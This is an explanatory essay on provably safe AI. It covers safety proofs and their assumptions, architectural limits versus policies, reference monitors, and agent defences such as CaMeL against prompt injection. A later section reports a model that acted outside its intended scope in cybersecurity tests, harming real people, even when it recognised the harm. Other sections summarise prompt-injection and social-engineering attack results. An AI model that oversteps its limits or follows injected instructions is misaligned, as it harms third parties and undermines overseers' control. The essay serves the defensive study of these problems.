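# Safety by architecture or by policy, and what "provably safe" AI would have to mean

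## What a safety proof states

Provably safe AI is a proposal to build AI systems with a mathematical proof that certain harms cannot occur, instead of relying on rules, training and human oversight. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called this "the only path" to artificial general intelligence that people can control, because even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) replied that proofs hold for systems of symbols, not for the world. Dickson's example is that engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not guarantee that the craft would land.

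A safety proof establishes an if-then statement, and the two sides are largely talking about different parts of it. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the strength of the link between the "if" and the "then", while Dickson doubts that anyone can make the "if" true. Formal verification, the discipline that produces such proofs, is decades older than the dispute and mostly concerns ordinary software and chips. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), a paper on medical software, cites a system that advises crews whether a helicopter can land on a moving warship. The system has roughly 150 proofs about its specification and 9,000 about its code.

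### The general form

Every safety proof has the same shape: if the environment behaves as modelled, and the system is as described, then the property holds. In symbols:

E ∧ S ⊢ P

E is the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. S is a description of the system, such as its program code. P is the specification, the exact statement of the property the proof establishes. The symbol ⊢ means P follows from E and S by logic alone.

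Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the premises as a single list of assumptions and points out that if the world changes and one of them stops being true, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to that world. So a guarantee can fail even when every line of its proof is correct. The surroundings may not behave as modeled in E, the actual machine may differ from its description S, or the property P may hold but turn out not to be what anyone wanted.

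### A proof by hand

Take a thermostat that reads the room temperature once a minute, and write T(n) for the temperature at reading n, in degrees Celsius.

- System: after a reading of 20 or less, the thermostat runs the heater for the next minute. After any higher reading it keeps the heater off.
- Environment: T(0) is 18. A minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees, and in a minute without heating the temperature does not rise.
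- Property: T(n) is never above 22.

Nobody can establish this by watching the room, because the property could still fail later. The usual tool is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves, so it always holds. Here the property can itself be the invariant.

Base case: T(0) = 18, and 18 ≤ 22.

For the induction step, suppose T(n) ≤ 22. If the heater runs for the next minute, then T(n) was 20 or less, so T(n+1) ≤ 20 + 2 = 22. If the heater stays off, then T(n+1) ≤ T(n) ≤ 22.

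This completes the proof. The base case proves the result for minute 0, and the induction step extends it to minute 1, then minute 2, and so on for every later minute. The model specifies only limits on how temperatures change, not the temperatures themselves, so this short proof covers infinitely many possible histories of the room.

Suppose sunlight through a window warms the room by a degree a minute while the heater is off. Starting from 21 degrees, the room reaches 22, 23, then 24, and the heater never comes on. The proof contains no mistake, but its heater-off case assumes that an unheated room does not get warmer, which is false of this room. No higher limit can be proved either, because under the new assumption nothing stops the temperature from rising. A stronger heater matters much less. If it adds up to 3 degrees a minute, the same argument proves a limit of 23 degrees rather than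 22. Whether a false assumption raises the limit by one degree or invalidates the entire guarantee depends on how the proof uses it.

Errors in the description or the property can go unnoticed just as easily. If the sensor reads 3 degrees low, the heater runs until the room is actually at 23 degrees, and the room can then reach 25 while the display never shows more than 22. And a room at 22 degrees satisfies the property even if a curtain touching the heater has caught fire.

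Real projects have had the same problem. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), a case study of payment software, reports a defect on which the environment model, the code and the emulator all agreed. Only a test against the production sandbox exposed it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) mentions an inaccurate model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept stale votes that the real code overwrites, so a theorem about the model need not hold for the code.

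The "if" can also go wrong for purely logical reasons. If the assumptions contradict one another, classical logic lets a prover derive anything from them. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45) into formal language. The system made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. The standard precaution is to exhibit at least one case in which all the assumptions hold together. Gopinath notes that this shows only that they can hold, not that they do in the deployed system.

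### Finding a proof and checking one

The thermostat was easy because the property was itself an invariant, which is often not the case. Consider a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, with the property that it never shows 7. The property is true, but it is not an invariant, because a counter at 5 satisfies it and shows 7 one step later. The prover has to find a stronger condition, "the counter is even", which is true at 0, stays true after adding 2, and rules out 7. Finding this condition takes some insight, but checking it takes only seconds.

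The gap between finding a proof and checking it becomes enormous as proofs get longer. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while Metamath, a system for fully formal mathematics, needs only 300 lines of code to check a proof, in time proportional to the proof's length.

Proof assistants make use of this gap. A proof assistant is a program in which a user writes a proof in a formal language and the machine checks each step. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* (Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk) describes a spectrum, from software that only checks a detailed human proof to powerful automatic provers that still need some human guidance. In the proof assistant Lean, every successful search ends in a proof term, a complete record of the proof that a small independent program can check. Such a record is called a proof certificate.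 Lean's checker, the kernel, has about 8,000 lines, according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026).

The same notes contain a security example whose proof has the same structure as the thermostat proof. A program reads a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", and must refuse if any of them is a "deny". The induction is on the number of entries before the "deny" instead of on minutes. If there are none, the program refuses at once. If one more entry is added at the front, it is either a "deny", and the program refuses, or an "allow", which the program skips, leaving the shorter list that it has already been shown to refuse.

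Checking a certificate does not depend on where it came from. The principle goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, whose approach, as Lawrence Paulson describes it, lets users add their own proof-finding code without compromising correctness. A careless or hostile prover may fail to produce a proof, but it cannot get a false one accepted as long as the checker works. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore set the rule that an AI system may write the code and the proof but not the proof-checker.

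A proof's guarantee depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it accepts only proofs whose conclusions really follow. In July 2026, Lean's kernel was found to be unsound. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, recounts how Ramana Kumar published a proof that exploited a kernel bug to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but the Lean developers (2026) report in the release notes that Kumar had demonstrated a way for one proof to exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore makes deception harder but does not rule it out. For cases it considers high-risk, including "unaligned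 AI", Lean's manual advises users to write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted environment and have a separate tool replay the proof against it.

### What the proof takes on trust

The kernel is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives a full example for OSS-Verify, a system that proves properties of compiled programs. The property is that, for every input smaller than 64 MB and every operating-system response in the model, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. The trusted base includes the formal model of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, the compiler used to build it, and the operating system and hardware on which the checker runs. This is a long list for a modest property, but most of the items are used in many proofs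 and so get far more scrutiny than any single program.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan (2026) tested such a boundary on lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any data under a gigabyte. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs in search of crashes. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside the proof. One was in an unverified archive reader, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The proof held up where it applied, which is good evidence for the method, but the faults show that calling a whole product "verified" can mislead when the proof covers only part of it.

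### Two senses of "safety"

In formal methods, "safety property" is a technical term. Leslie Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined it as a property that "states that something will not happen". In the simplest case, this means the system never reaches a bad state. A liveness property, by contrast, states that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, showed how to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original. A violation of a safety property can be identified after finitely many steps, but no finite observation can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen.

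This technical sense of "safety" differs from everyday usage. "The calculator never displays a wrong sum" is a safety property, though nobody gets hurt when it fails. "If someone presses the emergency stop, the machine eventually halts" is a liveness property, even if people near the machine would call it a matter of safety. Adding a two-second deadline makes it a safety property, because there is then a definite moment at which the machine has failed.

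Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter *Computer Things*, remarks that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there and does nothing. Deadlines are an exception, but for plain prohibitions the remark is right: a thermostat with a disconnected heater meets the 22-degree limit perfectly while the pipes freeze. Gopinath therefore asks for two bounds on the set of things a system can do:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

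L_max is the set of permitted behaviours, and L_min is the set of behaviours the system must remain capable of. A proof that shows only that the system's behaviours all fall within L_max could also hold for an AI system that refuses every useful task.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a specification and a verifier (the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the model). The paper uses "safety" in the broader sense common in AI, as stated in a footnote. Other writers do not always say which sense they mean, and when they don't, readers can only tell from the specification.

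### Proof, testing and probability

A proof covers every execution that the specification allows, whereas testing examines only a sample of what a system can do. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as ordinary code, and the researchers proved that this code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set, which no amount of testing could have shown.

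Tests do give estimates of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This "probably" is rather weak, because a car that fails on average once every million miles would still drive a million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the estimate no longer holds if conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

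Testing, however, can use the real machine in its real surroundings rather than models of them. Some qualities also cannot yet be stated in a form that can be proved. *AutoAssumption* (2026), on the automated design of algorithms for machine-learning systems, observes that the quality of a language model's answers depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, so only a benchmark can measure it.

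A theorem can also put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such probabilistic bounds alongside proofs that a violation never occurs. Suppose the thermostat's switch has at most a one in ten million chance of sticking in the "on" position in any given minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that the switch sticks during the year is at most 525,600 divided by 10,000,000, or about 5.3 percent. The earlier proof applies as long as the switch does not stick, so the probability that the room stays at or below 22 degrees all year is at least 94.7 percent. This arithmetic is as certain as the earlier induction, but the one in ten million figure is less certain and has to come from testing switches.

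## Rules written for people and limits built into systems

The thermostat in the earlier proof keeps a room at or below 22 degrees by switching off the heater. A landlord could instead post a notice asking tenants not to heat the room above 22. Tenants can ignore the notice, but to get past the thermostat they have to interfere with it, for instance by holding an ice cube against its sensor.

The notice is a policy, a rule addressed to people, organisations or models that are able to break it. The thermostat imposes an architectural limit, a feature of a system's construction that makes an action impossible as long as stated assumptions hold. A policy can fail because someone decides to break it or forgets it, while an architectural limit fails only if one of its assumptions is false, such as the assumption that the sensor measures the air in the room. A proof about the thermostat can include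 such assumptions as premises. A proof that the notice works would have to assume that tenants obey notices, which is what is in doubt.

### Three things called "policy"

A rule set by an organisation or a state is a policy in the sense just defined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A policy can also address models, as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* does by setting boundaries for how the company's own models behave. Microsoft opened a public consultation on the code in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft centres on human control and will guide model development from 2027.

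A document of this kind has no effect on a model until developers use it, usually in training. Training gives the model a disposition, or tendency to act in certain ways. People also call this a policy, as when they say that a model "has a policy" of refusing to write malware. A disposition makes the model more or less likely to follow a rule, but it is not itself a rule that can be broken. Developers have to run tests to find out how likely the model is to follow the rule.

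"Policy" also often refers to an access rule, a machine-readable rule that a program applies to each requested action before the action runs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents a specification for checking the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its access rules are kept in files called "policy packs". One sample agent may spend at most $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. When an agent requests a payment, a program compares the amount with the agent's limit and denies the request if the amount is higher, regardless of what the model has learned or what anyone has told it.

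The same sentence can be a policy or part of an architectural limit, depending on where someone puts it. "Never pay more than $5,000" is a policy when someone types it into the model's instructions. It becomes part of an architectural limit when it is an access rule in a program that checks every payment, provided that the agent cannot edit the rule or pay by another route.

### Hard cases

A speed limit on a road sign is a policy, while a speed governor, a device that cuts a lorry's engine power at 90 km/h, is an architectural limit. It works only if its sensor is accurate and the lorry's owner has not disconnected it. Even then, gravity can pull the lorry past 90 on a steep hill, because the governor only cuts engine power. The governor also prevents much less than the law forbids, since it allows a lorry to pass a school at 80. A law requiring every lorry to carry a governor is itself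 a policy, and owners can break it.

Suppose a storeroom is locked and its key hangs in the manager's office, under a rule that only the manager may use it. The door is an architectural limit for a visitor, assuming that the lock is sound and the key stays on its hook. The manager's assistant can reach the key, so only the rule keeps the assistant out. The limit on the visitor therefore depends partly on the assistant following the rule, and an honest description of that limit has to list this policy among its assumptions.

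An access rule that an administrator can edit is an architectural limit for the agent but only a policy for the administrator. Uchibeke's specification, for example, denies every request when the checking service is unavailable, but operators may reverse this during development or migration so that requests go through unchecked. Operators are expected not to leave the checks off in normal use, but nothing prevents them from doing so. The audit log records the change, which only helps others notice a breach. If the agent obtains the operator's password or persuades the operator to make the change, the agent is no longer limited either.

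Whether something is an architectural limit therefore depends on whose actions it is supposed to limit, which actions, and under what assumptions. Much of the disagreement about architecture comes from not saying whose actions are limited, since a limit on a model rarely limits the company that runs it.

### The argument for architecture

The idea that a system's design can regulate behavior as law does is older than AI agents. In the essay *Code Is Law* (2000), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the internet's software and hardware regulate what people do there. The internet's basic protocols carry data between networks regardless of content or sender, which made it hard for governments to control speech online. Lessig likened this design to a First Amendment written into the network's architecture.

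Fokou (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents in *PARALLAX*. Fokou argues that training and instructions improve a model's judgments but do not constrain its actions, much like a security rule that computer users are asked to follow but the operating system does not enforce. Fokou's design runs the model in a process that can only propose actions, and a separate program checks each proposal and carries out those that pass.

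Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People, companies and models can break any rule addressed to them.
2. Whoever enforces such a rule usually learns of a breach too late to stop it.
3. Training makes a model likely to follow a rule but guarantees no particular action.
4. A limit built into the system holds whatever the model intends.
5. So where even one breach would be unacceptable, people should build a limit instead of relying on a rule.

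### Broken rules and removable limits

A rule may do little to bind the organisation that wrote it, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, but it judges for itself whether they apply. For example, it would delay if it had a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and could not yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or if all its frontier competitors could make such a case and Anthropic had not matched their precautions.

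In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) cited ambiguous capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast before he heard the Sirens, is another hard case because the ropes held him whatever he wanted, but he also depended on his crew obeying an order not to untie him. Anthropic's pledge had no physical restraint like the ropes. Its chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

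Whether this counts as breaking a rule is disputed, though the answer matters little to anyone who was relying on the pause. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

A built-in limit would not necessarily have done better. If Anthropic had programmed its training computers to stop at a dangerous level of capability, it could have reprogrammed them unless someone else, such as a regulator, controlled the mechanism. The program would also have needed a measurement that Anthropic's staff did not have. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle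 the question. An owner can also remove a software limit more quietly than a public pledge. Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

The first premise is therefore a good reason to build limits on models, but it gives much less reason to expect a company's limits on itself to last once the company is no longer willing to keep them.

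### Late detection and unforeseen cases

A speeding fine arrives after the drive, and Uchibeke criticizes tools that evaluate AI agents for a similar delay, because they find patterns in completed runs but do not intercept individual actions. The delay matters most for acts that nobody can undo. Fokou's system saves a copy of a file before an agent deletes it, but it cannot recall a sent email. Checking an action beforehand avoids the problem and need not take long. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision.

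Prevention is also difficult because someone has to decide in advance what to forbid. A judge can recognise afterwards that an ambulance driver had an excellent reason to break a speed limit, but a speed governor limits the driver whatever the reason. At its strictest settings, Fokou's system stopped all 280 attacks in a test but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, including ordinary emails and file changes. Fokou acknowledges that such obstacles tempt users to switch the protection off.

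Rules fixed in advance can also permit too much. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that an agent can do something nobody authorised through a series of steps that are each allowed. It may be fine for an agent to read a confidential file or to send a message outside the company, but not to do the first and then the second. Designers can write rules that take earlier steps into account, as both Tallam and Fokou propose, but only for combinations that someone has thought of.

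Detailed written policies go out of date too. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future levels of capability was "overly rigid", and it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Revising a document is easy, but a built-in limit that nobody can change will sooner or later be wrong for some case and stay wrong. If somebody can change the limit, only a policy restrains that person.

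### Trained behaviour and written rules

Uchibeke calls training probabilistic because it shifts a model's overall behaviour without guaranteeing any individual output. In a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, for example, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's researchers then replayed the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Being able to recognise a harm did not reliably keep the model from attempting it, which is evidence against relying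 on a trained disposition alone. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Its staff had deliberately enabled internet access for this test, which is no longer their standard practice.

Still, probabilistic behaviour can be very reliable. Fokou first ran the attacks on three safety-trained models, and all three refused every harmful request, with or without the checking program. To test the checker, Fokou had to bypass the models and submit the harmful actions directly. The checker does have a use, because a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files in a brief trial. But the experiment does not show that the architecture works better than good training, because the trained models refused all of these attacks without it.

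The checker also relies on learned judgment. At its default settings it stopped 277 of the 280 attacks, or 98.9 percent, and blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions. With only 50 trials, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could still be about 6 percent. In Fokou's breakdown of 280 blocked attacks, fixed access rules stopped only 43. A stage that combines pattern-matching with a trained classifier stopped 163, a second language model stopped 73, and a simulated human reviewer stopped one. The three attacks that got through at the default settings did so because the second model misjudged them.

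Fixed rules avoid that uncertainty, but they depend on the skill of the person who writes them. Fokou's original rules failed to protect some files containing passwords and keys. Fokou found these gaps by testing and closed them. The published figures describe the repaired version, so they are weaker evidence of how well the rules would stop attacks that nobody had anticipated. Because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it until someone notices.

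### Whatever the model intends

The architectural limit in Fokou's design is the separation between the model and the program that acts. If the separation works as described, the model cannot carry out an action that the checker has not passed, even if the model is confused or an attacker has taken it over, because it has no other way to act on the computer. The model could still carry out a harmful action if the checker passed it. Someone could try to prove from the program's code that no action runs unchecked, but stopping every harmful action depends on the checker's judgment, and the evidence for that is a test score.

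A limit that works regardless of a model's intentions may still fail if the model is capable enough. Fokou names the program that checks and executes actions as the only trusted component and accepts that all protection fails if someone compromises it. The design also doesn't cover a model that persuades its users to do the harmful thing themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible, but a very capable machine would be better than its designers at finding their mistaken assumptions.

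There is also a political objection, which is that a limit that holds whatever the model intends also holds whatever its users want, and this gives power to the person who sets it. Lessig's essay was largely a warning about that power. A website for adults could accept a certificate that reveals only that the visitor is an adult, or it could require one that also reveals the visitor's name and address. Both designs keep children out, but programmers choose which one to build, and Lessig expected programmers to protect privacy only if the market or the law gave them a reason to.

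Lessig also described RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched users' hard disks and reported what it found to its maker. Users could hardly object, because they did not know about the practice. When it came to light, the company first defended it and then promised to stop. Lessig wrote that "people write the code" and that the remaining choice was whether the public would have a say in what they wrote.

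### Preventing an act and answering for it

Until the discovery, RealJukebox's users could not hold its maker accountable. A person or organisation is accountable for an act if they must explain it to others who can judge it and impose consequences. By this definition, Anthropic was partly accountable for dropping its pause commitment. It published its reasons, and outsiders judged them, some harshly. But the framework was voluntary, and the consequence Mowshowitz describes is a loss of trust, with some critics now treating AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

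A program cannot be accountable in this sense. Uchibeke's system gives a reason for every refusal, for instance that a payment exceeded the agent's $5,000 limit. That explains how the rule applies to the payment, but only the person who set the limit can defend it or lose a job over it. Microsoft also places accountability with people, saying that machines should be under effective human oversight and that the people who design and operate them should be answerable to everyone else.

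Suppose forged invoices trick the sample agent, with its limits of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day, into making five payments of $5,000 to a fraudster. Each payment is within both limits. The daily limit blocks a sixth, so the company loses no more than $25,000 that day. But the limit doesn't determine who should have checked the invoices, whether $25,000 was a sensible figure, or who should bear the loss. Someone has to answer for those matters, and the people judging the answer need evidence, such as logs of what the agent did. Dismissing the finance manager would not recover the money, though it might make the next manager more careful.

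Tallam takes up the old computer security principle that a system unable to prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Such a record is often enough for ordinary losses, because fines and compensation can repair much of the damage. It cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreparable, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to demand an explanation. In those cases, the designers of a built-in limit have to justify it before anyone depends on it, for example under a legal duty to supply the proof.

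## Limits enforced on an AI agent's actions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model inside an AI agent as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs. The guarantee then concerns only the component between the model and its tools, so nobody has to prove anything about the model.

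### The reference monitor

The idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data, a device or a program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements:

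1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. The monitor checks every access, without exception.
3. The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third requirement, nobody could know whether the monitor works correctly in all cases. Anderson applied the list to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson also put little weight on attempts by expert teams to break into such systems. Every known attempt had succeeded, and a failed one would have left the system's security unknown.

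### One tool call

Suppose a shop's agent reads a complaint and its model proposes a $120 refund. When Uchibeke's specification for checking agents' actions is combined with a sandbox, the refund goes through four stages.

1. **Request.** The model writes a structured message that names the refund tool and gives an amount, a currency and a reason code. No money moves yet, because the model has only produced text.
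2. **Check.** The runtime, the program that connects the model to its tools, holds the call and passes it to a checker. The checker denies the call if the agent's credential is inactive or does not cover refunds, or if no access rules for refunds exist. It then compares the amount with the agent's limit, and the currency and reason code with lists of permitted values.
3. **Execution.** If the call passes, the runtime runs the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach.
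4. **Result.** The tool's output, or the reason for a denial, goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

The checker and the sandbox enforce different limits. The checker inspects a request to run a command, but not everything the command does once it is running. The sandbox can cut off network access, but it cannot distinguish a proper refund from an excessive one.

Uchibeke, whose company developed the specification, tested the checker against people competing for a $5,000 bounty. With permissive access rules, social engineering worked on the model 74.6 percent of the time. Under restrictive rules, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. This is good evidence that strict rules can hold even when attackers persuade the model. But rules that refused every request would also have stopped all 879 attempts, so the result means little without knowing how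 many honest requests got through.

### A budget shared by two agents

The refund check needs only the details of one call, but a limit on total spending also needs a record of earlier calls. That check can give the wrong result when two agents use the record at the same time.

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000 and have already spent $40,000 of it. The first agent is about to spend $50,000. It reads the total, calculates that the new total would be $90,000, and approves the payment. Before the first agent updates the record, the second agent does the same. Each check was correct for the number it used, but the agents have spent $140,000. The error may not show up in the record, because if each agent writes down the total it calculated, the record will show $90,000.

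The property that should always hold is an invariant, like the temperature limit in the thermostat proof. With S for the total spent so far, it is:

S ≤ 100,000

To preserve it, the check and the update have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can run between them. For a request to spend an amount a, a single program carries out this step:

If S + a ≤ 100,000, set S to S + a and approve the payment. Otherwise, refuse it and leave S unchanged.

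The proof is again by induction. At the start S is $40,000, which is within the limit. If the program approves a request, the new total is at most $100,000, because the program checks this before approving. If it refuses, the total stays the same. In the example, the first request raises S to $90,000. The second would raise it to $140,000, so the program refuses, and $10,000 remains for a smaller request.

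*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses a similar example, in which requests for $45,000 and $60,000 together exceed a budget of $100,000. In its design, agents can only propose changes, and a central program with access to the whole state decides on each proposal. Sterling proves that this program preserves the invariants for any proposal, even one written by an attacker.

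The proof covers only the invariant as written. If the company meant $100,000 a year and the programmer resets S every month, the system will allow twelve times the intended spending. S must also count every payment. A payment made outside the central program does not raise S, so the invariant can hold while the company overspends. This is why Anderson required the monitor to check every access.

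### Keeping track of where data came from

Some rules depend on where data came from. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before a tool uses the data. As *SPA* (2026) explains, confidentiality labels keep sensitive data away from people who are not allowed to see it, while integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing sensitive actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, all of which involved a failure to control information flow.

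The best-known design for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

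1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan line by line, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it cannot act on any instructions in the email.
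4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies the access rule for email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings do not already list the address as trusted, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

Separating the models protects the plan, because the planning model wrote every step without seeing the email. Untrusted data cannot add a branch to the plan, but it can still determine which branch runs, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

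The labels protect the values the plan uses. Without them, a hostile email could still put the wrong address into a correct plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two labels on each value: *Sources* records where it came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. Each access rule is a small function that examines a requested call and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Another system, FIDES, keeps one combined label for everything its planner has read, so one untrusted email can affect how it treats every later action.

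### Tests with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. They adapted it for groups of agents that delegate work to one another. They switched off CaMeL's access rules, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted data. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded.

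| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL matter because each agent, taken alone, was working as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that CaMeL's guarantee for single agents does not in general extend to a group of agents. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, restores the guarantee by keeping instructions and data in separate channels when one agent calls another, and passing the labels along with the data.

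GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defense, so the benchmark cannot show what CaMeL adds to it. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. For models like GPT-5.5, the case for CaMeL rests on its guarantee, which does not depend on anyone having anticipated the attack.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) strengthens that guarantee by using the proof assistant Lean to prove an information-flow theorem about the program that runs the agent. Roughly, changing the untrusted data cannot change the probability of any result labelled as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code, and programmers have to mark any exceptions explicitly. It does not prove that every attack will fail, and attacks still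 succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce liveness properties, such as a requirement that the agent eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. In a test, it caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison deliberately favors their system, since the researchers chose properties that CaMeL's call-by-call rules cannot naturally express.

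*ATrust* (2026) instead adjusts what the agent may trust as it works. Across ten combinations of benchmark and model, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.18 to 4.48 percent, and in eight of the ten the agent scored higher on usefulness than without a defence. That may be good enough for a travel assistant, but an attacker who can try thousands of times will probably get through.

### What the guarantee covers

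A correctly built monitor gives this guarantee:

Every action that runs belongs to the permitted set.

The safety argument for a monitor holds if every action passes through the monitor, the monitor applies its rules correctly, and the agent cannot change the monitor or its rules. The argument does not depend on the model's behaviour, so a company can replace the model without redoing the argument. For most current designs, however, the argument is informal. Tallam argues from a governance architecture's structure that it is correct, but does not prove this formally. ElBendary (2026) also gives correctness arguments rather than proofs in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*.

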